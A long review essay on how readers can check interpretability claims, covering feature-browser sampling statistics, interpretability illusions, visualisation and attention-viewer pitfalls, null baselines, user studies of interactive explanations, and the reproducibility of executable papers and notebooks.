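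Anthropic had listed 22 safety-related features from a dictionary of one million, and the same reader could match only 7 of them to features listed for a dictionary of 34 million. A commenter was 80% confident that more matches existed, but said that nobody outside Anthropic could look for them without the company's support. Readers therefore couldn't use the browser to settle whether a particular feature was missing, though they could check the features they found.

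### How much a sample can prove

Suppose a reader draws *n* activations at random from all the tokens on which a feature was active, and every one of them fits the label. If the true share of exceptions is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest exception rate that is still compatible with the sample at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

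If a reader checks n random activations and finds no exceptions, they can be 95% confident that the exception rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred activations without an exception put the rate below about 3%, but with ten the exact bound is 26%. Bricken and colleagues report that all ten random examples of their DNA feature above a strength of 6.0 were DNA sequences. That result alone would still allow about a quarter of the strong activations to be something else, although they had further evidence, including a simple DNA-recognising program whose output correlated with the feature at 0.8.

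If a page shows only the strongest 0.1% of activations, a reader cannot use it to check claims about the rest. Out of a million activations, the reader sees at most a thousand, and the page would look the same whether the other 999,000 all fit the label or all contradicted it. The ratio of probabilities that separates verification from persuasion is therefore exactly 1 for any claim about those 999,000.

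The Arabic feature shows how large the difference can be. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic's share of those tokens is 98% where the feature's strength is above 5 and 25% where it is barely active. A reader who looks at twenty strong activations has a 67% chance (0.98<sup>20</sup>) of seeing only Arabic. If the twenty are drawn from all activations, the chance falls to 1.5% (0.81<sup>20</sup>), so the reader will almost certainly see that the feature sometimes responds to other things.

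Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had concentrated too much on the strongest examples, which can make a neuron with several meanings look as if it had one. They therefore divided the range of activations from zero to the maximum into eleven equal intervals and sampled snippets from each. This shows the weak activations, but it gives a nearly empty interval at the top as much space as a crowded one at the bottom. The outside reader of the 2024 paper suggested fixing this by printing beside each interval the share of activations it contains.

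The rule of three assumes the draws are independent, so twenty tokens from one newspaper article provide much less evidence than twenty from different documents. It also assumes the reader decided beforehand what would count as an exception. Most importantly, it applies only to the collection of text the authors sampled from.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), an early study of Google's language model BERT, examines that last restriction. Its annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, separately for several collections of text. A neuron often seemed to encode a single simple idea within one collection, but the annotators found about 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to any ordinary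 collection covering only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. The illusion also occurred with directions that combine several neurons, so replacing neurons with features doesn't automatically remove it.

The annotators also saw patterns in 14% of sentence sets that the researchers had assembled at random. A set can therefore look meaningful by chance, and a reader browsing alone doesn't know how often that happens.

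Later work extended the warning to interventions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a few directions in a model's activations can change its behaviour as predicted even when the model doesn't represent the information in those directions. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites the BERT result in arguing that researchers shouldn't trust an explanation just because it is visually plausible. Biderman, Khan and colleagues want an explanation to predict the model's behaviour on data unlike the data that suggested the explanation.

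### Synthetic images

Vision researchers can avoid choosing a collection by constructing an image from scratch. A program starts with noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels accordingly and repeats this many times. Left alone, it tends to produce high-frequency noise that excites the neuron and means nothing to a person, so researchers subtract a penalty:

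$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \big(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

Here *s* is the activation, *R* is a penalty that is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The researchers choose both *R* and λ, and the image the reader sees reflects those choices as well as what activates the neuron. An image may be smooth because the penalty is lower for smooth images.

Feature visualization became a standard part of Distill's articles on vision networks. It shows a single image that activates a neuron extremely strongly, so a reader learns little about neurons that seldom fire strongly, such as the curve detectors in the Circuits thread.

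Methods from psychology can measure how much people learn from such an image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in a vision network, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it more. Synthetic images were informative, since participants who saw them answered correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But accuracy was higher, at 92%, with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

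The same group then set a task closer to a mechanistic claim. In *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked participants which of two patches of a photograph, when covered, would change the unit's activation more. Participants without any visualisation were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 68%, a much smaller gain than their vividness would suggest. Other aids, such as ordinary photographs, raised it to 66 or 67%.

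Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* whether a unit's synthetic image has to reflect the network's normal behaviour. They built networks whose synthetic images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to what the units did with ordinary photographs. They also found that unmanipulated networks process synthetic images very differently from photographs, which is more troubling because few readers need to worry about sabotage.

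More recent methods produce clearer pictures. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine a feature's activation with a diffusion model, an image generator trained on photographs. They compared their method with two older ones on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3. Four people and two AI models, who weren't told which method produced which images, rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 and 1.95 for the older ones. The raters' written descriptions also agreed with each other somewhat more for the new method.

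These ratings measure clarity. A generator that has learned from photographs will produce recognisable objects whether or not the recognisable part is what excites the feature. Zhou and colleagues made sure that the three methods reached similar levels of activation, so the clearer images do activate the feature. But matching the activation does little to establish what the feature responds to. In another experiment, they produced four images with nearly the same activation, between 16.1 and 17.7, while steering the generator more and more strongly towards a text prompt. The images looked quite different, and each might suggest a different name for the feature.

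The raters could all agree on a description that is wrong. To test the description, the researchers would have had to ask the raters to predict the feature's response to new photographs, as Borowski and colleagues did. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns that affect the model.

### Attention viewers

An attention viewer shows which tokens an attention head reads from. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic released in May 2026, with demonstrations on Google's small open model Gemma 3 and some heads from Claude Haiku 3.5. The reader picks a head from a scatter plot, which can rank heads by measures such as the induction score, and sees texts in which that head's attention was strong. Colours mark the tokens with the highest attention, and hovering over a token shows which earlier tokens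 it attends to.

Anthropic had previously studied one of the heads because it helps Haiku track the width of a line of text. The team saw in the viewer that it also connects the two halves of long words and of years, which the model splits into pieces such as "1" and "776". When the team put one year after another into a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, though anyone looking at the examples in the viewer would conclude that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999. The attention patterns and a more detailed breakdown into features had shown no sign of this limit.

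Another head appeared to attend between places and people, with no obvious rule. Anthropic's internal viewer accepts any text, so the team tried their own sentences and noticed that the head seemed to attend to the odd one out. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one was foreign. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The result is strong for those sentences, but when the team returned to ordinary text, many examples didn't clearly fit the rule, and they concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does.

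In both cases, moving from inspecting examples to varying them by writing new ones produced the decisive evidence. The open-source release does not include the text box for writing new examples, but readers who can program can connect the interface to a model of their own.

Attention patterns are also hard to interpret because, by the middle of a network, the numbers stored at a word's position include information that earlier heads copied there from other words. Luger and colleagues found the odd-one-out head attending from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A reader who saw only the attention pattern would have missed the connection to Zambia.

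Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, make this mixing their main objection to attention maps as explanations. They shuffled the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the first layer), added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and found that the maps still looked linguistically structured. They don't report how structured the maps looked or who judged them, so the result is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. It does show that the ordinary display lacked a map of the same head after the input feature it supposedly responds to had been destroyed.

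### Null baselines

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any interpretability method that finds an explanation in a network known to contain none.

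Its simplest example is a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, as about one in twenty would be by chance. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also did better than guessing.

Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations but not the success of the probe. For that, the researchers trained the same probe on many random networks and calculated

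$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where *T*<sub>obs</sub> is the probe's accuracy on the trained network, *T*<sup>(b)</sup> its accuracy on the *b*-th random one, and *B* the number of random networks. With 100 random versions of BERT, the result was sobering. Probes on every layer of the trained model recognised positive reviews far better than guessing, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the random networks. When the task was to recognise parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

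The other layers can still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words and random layers pass it along. The baseline separates what training added from what was already there, and sometimes it supports the original claim. The researchers repeated an experiment that used a small language model's activations to locate places on the map. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's final layers stayed clearly above the random ones.

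Bricken and colleagues had published a baseline of this kind. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model, trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model and added its features to the browser. Many of these features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Bricken and colleagues couldn't make sense of most of the others and invited readers to look for themselves. They concluded that training the model creates richer structure than the text alone would produce.

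A later study by Heap and colleagues, which *Dead Salmons* summarises, found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. The two findings may be more compatible than they sound, because a feature that responds only to "span" is easy to describe and so can count as interpretable, even though random weights are enough to produce it. The comparison does show that a page of sensible labels doesn't prove the network learned something.

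A baseline can also show that critics have overstated their case. Abdelhalim and colleagues tried to predict from BERT's embeddings which properties people associate with a word, then repeated the test with the properties shuffled. On three standard lists of properties, the real scores were 0.25, 0.18 and 0.74, and the shuffled scores were 0.10, 0.06 and 0.30. The real scores were at least 2.4 times the shuffled ones on every list, yet the researchers describe the two as nearly the same. An artefact accounts for a good part of the headline score, but far from all of it. Readers can judge this for themselves when both scores appear side by side.

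### Displays that can prove a claim wrong

Most of what a feature page needs to work as a test is easy to add. The page should open on a random sample from the whole range of activations, with the strongest examples one click away, and state what share of activations each interval contains. A second random sample, drawn from text that fits the feature's label, would show where the feature fails to activate as expected. For vision neurons, showing random photographs from several activation levels beside the synthetic image would serve the same purpose.

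A baseline works best when readers don't know which display is the baseline. If an article mixed one real feature page with nineteen from a network with shuffled weights, a reader who guessed would have a 5% chance of picking the real one. The formula above uses the same calculation, and twenty random networks are enough to bring its smallest possible *p*-value below 0.05. For large models, *Dead Salmons* lists baselines that take less compute because they need no retraining, such as randomising a single block of layers or rotating the activations at random.

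Labels can be tested too. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the written explanation of a feature and asked whether the feature promotes particular words. It promoted half of the words, so guessing would give 50%. Claude got 74% right for features and 58% for neurons. An interactive page could let readers answer the same question before showing them the answer.

None of this helps if the claim is too vague for any example to contradict it. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 answer multiple-choice questions and found that none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that the head picks out whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Every example they looked at fitted this description, but they don't count that as confirmation because the description is still too imprecise for them to recognise an example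 that doesn't fit.

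## Whether interaction improves understanding or only confidence

A display that could expose a false claim helps only if readers use it and draw the right conclusion. Experiments on interactive formats have measured four outcomes, and a good result on one is only weak evidence of a good result on the others. Engagement is what readers do, such as how long they stay and which controls they use. Felt understanding is how well they think they understand, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Measured understanding is how well they answer questions that have right answers. Error detection is whether they can tell a false claim from a true one.

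To verify a claim, a reader must be able to detect errors in it. A reader can enjoy an article, feel sure they understood it and pass a quiz on its contents even though its central claim is wrong, and may score higher on the quiz for having absorbed that claim thoroughly.

### How many readers use the controls

*Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles* (Conlen, Kale and Heer, 2019) recorded what people did with three interactive articles on the open web. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) reports the details, mostly for readers on laptops and desktop computers, for whom the articles were designed.

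| Article | Median time on the page | Main interactive feature | More detailed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| An introduction to musical rhythm | 86 seconds | 85% of readers played the beats | Median of two plays for each example song |
| A beginner's guide to dimensionality reduction | 116 seconds | Readers hovered over a median of four artworks | About 45% opened details of an algorithm; about 15% did so and then explored the figure |
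| How to tune a guitar | 78 seconds | Readers plucked a median of 22 strings | 14% played an example of beat frequencies; 2% changed it |

The guide to dimensionality reduction, a set of techniques for drawing complicated data on a flat page, is the closest of the three to an interpretability article. Its slider changed how the figure arranged a collection of artworks, but the median reader never touched it. Only about 5% of readers went back and forth between moving the slider and looking at the artworks. Conlen concluded that readers weren't examining what the slider did. Readers need to go back and forth in this way to check a claim by varying a setting, so a count of clicks would overstate how many people were checking anything.

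Readers were much more willing to use a control when the story depended on it. So perhaps half of an article's readers will never see the random samples and null baselines discussed in the previous section if the article puts them behind a button.

Readers changed the beat frequencies in only 2% of the guitar article's 27,603 desktop sessions, but that is still about 550 sessions, and a single sceptic among those readers could find a mistake and publish it. The articles' readers were also mostly casual visitors, and a researcher who doubts a rival's result has more reason to try every control. But the logs don't record whether anyone used the controls to test a claim.

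### Research articles with and without interaction

Fred Hohman told the digital journalism website Storybench that interactive techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". He co-wrote a 2020 review that connected the design of interactive articles with research on learning, drawing on theory and earlier findings from education, journalism and visualisation. Retention is one measure of understanding, but people can retain a false claim as easily as a true one. Few experiments have used research articles.

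*!nteractivesPub* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an editor for putting videos and working demonstrations inside a paper. The researchers gave eight people an interactive article and another eight a PDF that had the same text and figures but only linked to the videos and demonstrations. The interactive group used about two of the three types of content on average, compared with 1.2 for the PDF group. This result is about engagement, and it is unsurprising because the PDF group had to follow a link or scan a code.

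The other result concerned felt understanding. Readers rated three statements, such as whether they found the language of journal articles intimidating, and the interactive group averaged 4.24 out of 5 against 3.87. Wang and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, with *p* below 0.05. Their own figures don't support that. With eight people in each group and standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.60,

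$$t = \frac{4.24 - 3.87}{\sqrt{0.50^2/8 + 0.60^2/8}} \approx 1.3$$

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.2. They also report a significant correlation of 0.40 between felt understanding and the range of content that the interactive group used, but with eight people a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant. The study is compatible with a real benefit and with none, and it did not test whether anyone had understood the article.

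Patel, Kuo and Wenzel tested this in *Do Interactive Simulations in Journal Articles Promote Learning?* Undergraduates studied a psychology article that explained its experimental tasks with images, with videos or with simulations that let readers try the tasks. The simulations did better on both a test of understanding and a questionnaire about the readers' own impressions. The published abstract gives neither the number of students nor the size of the benefit.

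A student project on the same question, *I conducted this HCI research with myfriends*, separates the kinds of learning more clearly, although it had only nine participants. Those who used simulations were best at explaining the experimental tasks to an imagined friend, averaging 3.17 against 2.50 for text and images. They were worst at recalling details such as the sample size, with 42% correct against 58%. They also spent about 29 minutes on the article, compared with 19 for the text group, so any advantage may have come partly from the extra time.

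Participants in the project were also asked to name limitations of the study they had read about. This question came closer to asking for criticism than any other in these experiments, and the simulations gave no advantage on it. A sample of nine is too small to rule out an effect, but trying out a task could plausibly teach readers how it works without helping them see what is wrong with the experiment.

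### What larger groups learned about AI

Two larger experiments used interactive explanations of AI. They taught accepted ideas rather than new mechanistic claims, but both tested what people had learned.

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered comparison with 605 participants. About a third used one of four interactive tutorials from Google, another third read one of the same tutorials as a PDF, and the rest received no tutorial. Before and after, everyone answered questions about realistic cases, such as a company that screens job applicants with AI. Adjusted for earlier scores, the interactive group's final scores were about one percentage point higher than the PDF group's. The standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 5 points worse to 7 points better, so a large benefit on this test is unlikely.

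Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interactive simulations are effective, mainly because the interactive group improved between the two tests. This is weak evidence, because the no-tutorial group sometimes improved too. On one topic, the interactive group's score rose from 53% to 67% and the no-tutorial group's from 46% to 58%. On questions about topics it hadn't studied, the interactive group did beat the no-tutorial group, but its advantage over the PDF group could easily have been due to chance.

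The interactive and PDF groups didn't differ in how well they felt they understood the material either, which counts against the suspicion that interaction mainly inflates confidence. People who used the controls more did not reliably learn more. In the tutorial on language models, where readers could change a sentence and see how the model's predictions changed, some scores fell, as they did in both comparison groups.

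*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result. The tool it describes runs the small language model GPT-2 in the reader's browser and shows how text passes through it. Ninety non-experts each studied the tool, a popular blog post or a popular video, then took a seven-question quiz without access to the material. Those who used the tool got 73.3% right, significantly more than either of the other groups.

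The video group had an illusion of understanding. They rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored as low on the quiz as the blog's readers. One person who rated theirs 4 out of 5 admitted to not remembering the details once the quiz began. In this case the passive video produced unearned confidence, while the interactive tool's users scored higher.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from interaction. Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of the same tutorial, but Cho and colleagues compared three explanations by different people, and their own interactive tool also had new diagrams and step-by-step guidance. The tool's clearest advantage over the blog was in teaching how settings such as temperature, which its users could adjust with a slider, affect the generated text. Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the 128 participants for failing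 attention checks or spending too little time, so the result applies to fairly diligent learners. Their experiment is good evidence that a carefully designed tool can teach better than popular alternatives. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is a cleaner test of interactivity, though its few questions did not closely match what the tutorials taught and could have missed a modest benefit.

Preferences are a poor substitute for either test. In *Diffusion Explainer* (2023), a study of a similar tool for image generators, 44 of 56 participants preferred the tool to a blog post and found it easier to understand. But in *exploRNN* (2020), which compared an interactive lesson on an older type of neural network with a text, readers of the text did better on recall, even though the lesson appeared to make the material seem easier and may have led to deeper understanding. The researchers suggested that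 an interactive environment that presents information step by step might give people an "illusion of knowing". Participants chose when to stop studying and take the test, so those who felt ready too early would have lost marks.

### Non-experts who ran interventions

In the studies so far, people changed at most a model's input or settings. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets non-experts carry out activation patching on a 70-billion-parameter model. Its browser tool shows a grid for each prompt, and each cell contains the token closest to the model's internal state at one layer and position. To patch, a user drags a cell from one prompt's grid to another's and sees whether the answer changes.

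The experiment compared 32 people assigned to PatchLens with 29 assigned to Transformer Explainer. Both tools are interactive, so the comparison can't show whether either is better than a static page.

Twenty-one PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one user of Transformer Explainer, although both tools accept any text. The PatchLens tutorial seems to have shown users what to ask. One of its prompts, "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", demonstrates that the model has no information about the user beyond what is in the prompt. Three people wrote their own versions of this test, one by asking for their mother's name. An interactive article could use a similar tutorial to teach readers to write tests that a claim might fail.

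This activity did not lead to better scores. On average, PatchLens users answered 7.44 of 13 questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers to 0.34 more, so PatchLens users may have learned less, or about the same, but probably not much more. One question used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught. Without that question, the gap shrinks from 1.22 to 0.91.

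PatchLens users scored lower than Transformer Explainer users (57% versus 67%) but rated their ability to explain the material slightly higher (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5). After converting the ratings to percentages, Lincroft and colleagues found that self-ratings exceeded accuracy on six of nine learning objectives for PatchLens and one of nine for Transformer Explainer. The conversion is arbitrary, and guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right, so these figures can't show that either group was overconfident. The comparison between groups is more informative because the same conversion applies to both, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically. The comparison suggests that people who run their own interventions can feel as capable as others while knowing somewhat less.

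In an earlier workshop, thirteen philosophy graduate students used a notebook to read a model's intermediate states. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but they struggled to generalise from it. One found that a model had ranked "steward" highly as the female counterpart of "pilot" before settling on another answer, and was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Some students became less confident, particularly those who had been most confident at the start. Several had no view on whether the technique was reliable, or trusted it because of who was running the workshop. These students could use the method without being able to judge its reliability, which is a serious obstacle to detecting errors.

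### Overtrust among people who should know better

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. According to Lincroft and colleagues' summary of the study, practitioners trusted the output too much and applied it beyond what the methods support. These tools explain predictions without examining the model's internal circuits, so the study is indirect evidence about mechanistic claims. However, its participants resembled the technically competent readers for whom interactive articles are often written.

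In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues looked for an illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In the study, 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers, none of them specialists, used explanations of individual predictions to work out how a model behaved in general. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it, so it matters whether people rate themselves before or after a test. In the PatchLens study, people rated themselves after the quiz, which had probably already corrected some overconfidence, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for ratings without a test.

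In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) hypothesized that letting people question explanations interactively would improve both the decisions they make with AI advice and their opinion of the explanations. People found the AI's help more useful, but their decisions improved little, and the interaction may have reinforced their existing biases. A person who already suspects that a certain feature matters can use the controls to look for confirmation. The same could easily happen with a feature browser.

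Learning how a model works can also make people distrust its correct answers. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and its limitations did not stop people from accepting its incorrect recommendations, but did make them ignore correct ones more often. Measuring only their scepticism would have made the lesson look like a success. A two-hour workshop studied by Clerc and colleagues did make students more accurate at judging a model's responses, so people can learn this skill.

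### Whether scientific pictures persuade by themselves

Sceptics of interactive formats sometimes argue that a scientific-looking figure makes people believe the text beside it. *Why Change My Design* (2023) calls interactive explanations a "powerful rhetorical device" and uses them to persuade people to accept changes to misleading charts. Such explanations would be a problem if they persuaded people of false claims as easily as true ones.

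The best-known evidence came from neuroscience. In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported that readers rated an article's scientific reasoning more highly when it came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no image. Michael and colleagues tried to build on this finding but couldn't reproduce it. They then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and combined the results with the original data. In 2013 they concluded that a brain image had little or no influence.

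Tal and Wansink reported that adding a simple graph to a text about a medicine increased belief that the medicine worked, even though the graph only repeated the text. They attributed this to graphs looking scientific. In 2018 Dragicevic and Jansen published four attempts to replicate the result. The text with a graph was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. They also found that the graph slightly helped people judge how well the medicine worked.

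The general claim that pictures persuade by themselves is therefore weak. But these experiments used a single fixed image, and interactive figures could still mislead readers by making them feel they have checked something. That feeling is a more plausible source of false confidence than the figure's appearance. For example, opening ten sensible feature pages can feel like a test of the claim even if the authors picked those pages.

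### An experiment with planted errors

None of the reading experiments described above tested whether people notice a false research claim. Researchers could test this by writing true and false versions of the same interpretability article and publishing each in static, interactive and executable form.

Induction heads would make good material. The true article would describe a real induction head, and the false article would make the same claim about the simpler head mentioned earlier, which can look similar on ordinary text but fails on repeated random tokens. Readers of the interactive version could choose between several passages, one of them random, and readers of the executable version could try any text in a notebook. The static version would have to print all the interactive version's displays in an appendix. Otherwise, the experiment would confuse the benefit of interaction with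 the benefit of seeing more evidence.

A study would need several pairs of articles with different types of error to show which format helps with which error. If a programming mistake had produced a wrong ablation result, for example, an interactive figure would display the wrong number, and only people with the code would have a good chance of finding the cause.

Each participant would read one true and one false article, on different subjects but in the same format, and estimate the probability that each central claim is correct. Anyone who rejected a claim would have to explain what was wrong with it, so that a lucky guess wouldn't count. All groups should have the same time limit, because the simulation readers took much longer in the student project. Participants should know how to run a notebook, or the executable version would mainly test their programming.

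Suppose that 30% of static readers detect the planted error and the researchers want to be able to notice a rise to 50%. For a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, each group needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.3(1-0.3)+0.5(1-0.5)\big]}{(0.5-0.3)^2} \approx 90$$

readers, or about 270 for three formats. Correcting for three comparisons between formats raises this to about 120 per group. A smaller improvement, from 30% to 40%, would take more than 350 per group even without the correction. The reading study by Wang and colleagues, with eight people in each group, and the student project, with nine in all, were far too small to find effects like these.

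Readers of an interactive article might catch more errors only because the format makes them suspicious of everything. Suppose static readers reject 30% of false claims and 10% of true ones, while interactive readers reject 50% and 35%. The interactive readers catch more errors, but their rejections are less informative, because a rejection is only about 1.4 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, compared with three times in the static group. Studies should therefore mainly score discrimination, which is the difference between the two rejection rates or a similar measure. If 10% of readers reject the true article in every format, a study needs about 125 readers per group to detect a 20-point improvement in that difference.

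The probability estimates would also show whether readers are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims they rate 80% likely to be true are true. If readers of the interactive version gave more extreme estimates but were no better at telling true claims from false ones, the format would have increased only their confidence. If they were better at it, and their confidence rose only as much as their accuracy, supporters of interactive formats would have the evidence they now lack.

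The value of such an improvement would depend on how many people check a paper. If each reader has a 30% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one of two independent readers finds it is 51%. Raising the individual rate to 50% increases this to 75%. With ten readers, the chance is 97% even at the 30% rate. A format that improves error detection would therefore matter most for papers that few people examine closely, provided that whoever finds an error reports it.

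## Executable papers and how often their code still runs

A reader who suspects a mistake in the computation behind a figure needs the authors' code, which an executable paper supplies. This helps only if the code still runs, and in most large tests of public notebooks, more than half of the notebooks failed to run.

### From Claerbout to Jupyter

In the early 1990s the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout and his students began producing electronic documents whose figures a reader could delete and rebuild from the data and code with a single command. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2023) traces another kind of executable document, the notebook, to the commercial program Mathematica in 1988. IPython followed in 2001, and in 2014 it grew into Jupyter, which supports many programming languages and is now the most familiar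 format. Sweave and knitr do a similar job for the statistical language R.

A Jupyter notebook is divided into cells of text or code. Authors can run the code cells in any order, as often as they like, and variables stay in memory until they restart the program. This interactivity is convenient for exploring data, but *Ten Simple Rules for Reproducible Research in Jupyter Notebooks* (2018) traces many of the format's reproducibility problems to it.

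### What publishers tried

In 2011 Elsevier held the Executable Paper Grand Challenge, a competition to design papers that readers could run. In 2014 the journal F1000Research published a "living figure" about fruit flies that readers could redraw with different settings and other laboratories could add data to. The commercial platform Code Ocean stores an article's code and data with the software they need, so readers can run everything in a browser. Reviewers for the journal Image Processing On Line examine the source code as well as the article, and readers can try each method on their own images. Under the CODECHECK scheme, an independent person runs a paper's code and issues a certificate recording which results the code reproduced.

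These projects differ in who does the checking. A living figure or a Code Ocean capsule lets readers do it, but the reading studies suggest that most will not. CODECHECK and Image Processing On Line assign the checking to a particular person before or around publication. CODECHECK and the reproducibility review at the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* also let the checker ask the authors about problems, according to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026).

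The life sciences journal eLife went furthest in putting running code inside the article. In 2020 it launched Executable Research Articles with the software company Stencila. Tsang and Maciocci explained in *Welcome to a new ERA of reproducible publishing* that readers could open the code behind a figure, edit it and rerun it in the browser. Their edits disappeared when they closed the page, and they could not yet comment on the code, so a reader who found a mistake could not show it to the next reader. eLife promised "minimal checks" that the code ran without errors and otherwise presented it as the authors had written it.

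Authors could apply to publish an executable version of their paper only after eLife had published the ordinary one. Preparing it took between a few hours and three weeks, and at launch nobody could cite it separately. It had to use R or Python, with data in tables. eLife paid for the computing, and Stencila promised to keep old versions of software libraries available.

*Announcing the next phase of Executable Research Articles* (Guizzardi, Bentley and Maciocci) reported six such articles about six months after the launch. By 2023 there were 12, and Samuel and Mietchen noted that eLife had added none for over a year. eLife's *Executable Research Articles* collection still lists 12. The technology evidently worked well enough to publish with, but authors had no reason to spend up to three weeks on a second version that brought them no separate credit. Distill had much the same problem with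 interactive articles.

### How a notebook stops working

The most common failure is a missing library. A notebook runs on its author's computer because the author has installed the libraries it imports. Unless the author lists them somewhere, a new computer won't have them. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) tried to run 42,546 notebooks from GitHub repositories with at least four stars for *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* Of these, 81.5% failed, and a missing module caused 68% of the failures. Only about a quarter of the notebooks came with a file listing the software they need.

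Listing a library without its version is not enough, because libraries change. Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, give the example of a notebook that sorts data into classes numbered 1 to 7. The notebook used to run, but it now crashes because newer versions of the XGBoost library require the numbering to start at 0. A crash shows the reader that something has changed, but a library that handles the same command slightly differently can alter the result without any warning.

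Missing data is another common reason that code fails to run. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) examined code from the papers that *Nature* published in 2024 and ran 19 notebooks by hand, spending up to an hour on each notebook's errors. Eleven failed because they needed data files that were neither in the repository nor linked from the paper. Many of these notebooks contained placeholder file paths and didn't indicate where to get the data.

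Running cells out of order causes a subtler problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe a deep learning tutorial that calls a function named softmax, which the accompanying text says the notebook provides, but no cell defines it. The saved output is still valid, presumably because the author's session still held a definition that the author had since moved or deleted. This problem is rare in popular notebooks, since only about 1% of the failures in their sample began with an undefined name of this kind. Cell order can matter a great deal in less polished notebooks. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that when the researchers behind a large GitHub study went back and tried different cell orders, the share of notebooks they could reproduce rose from 4.90% to 15.04%.

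Finally, hosts sometimes delete code or the software environment it runs in. Samuel and Mietchen found 122 dead links to repositories, against more than 5,000 that still worked, so dead links were a small part of the problem for fairly recent papers. The software environment can disappear sooner than the code. Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, runs notebooks in a standard environment and publishes copies of it, but copies more than two years old can no longer be downloaded.

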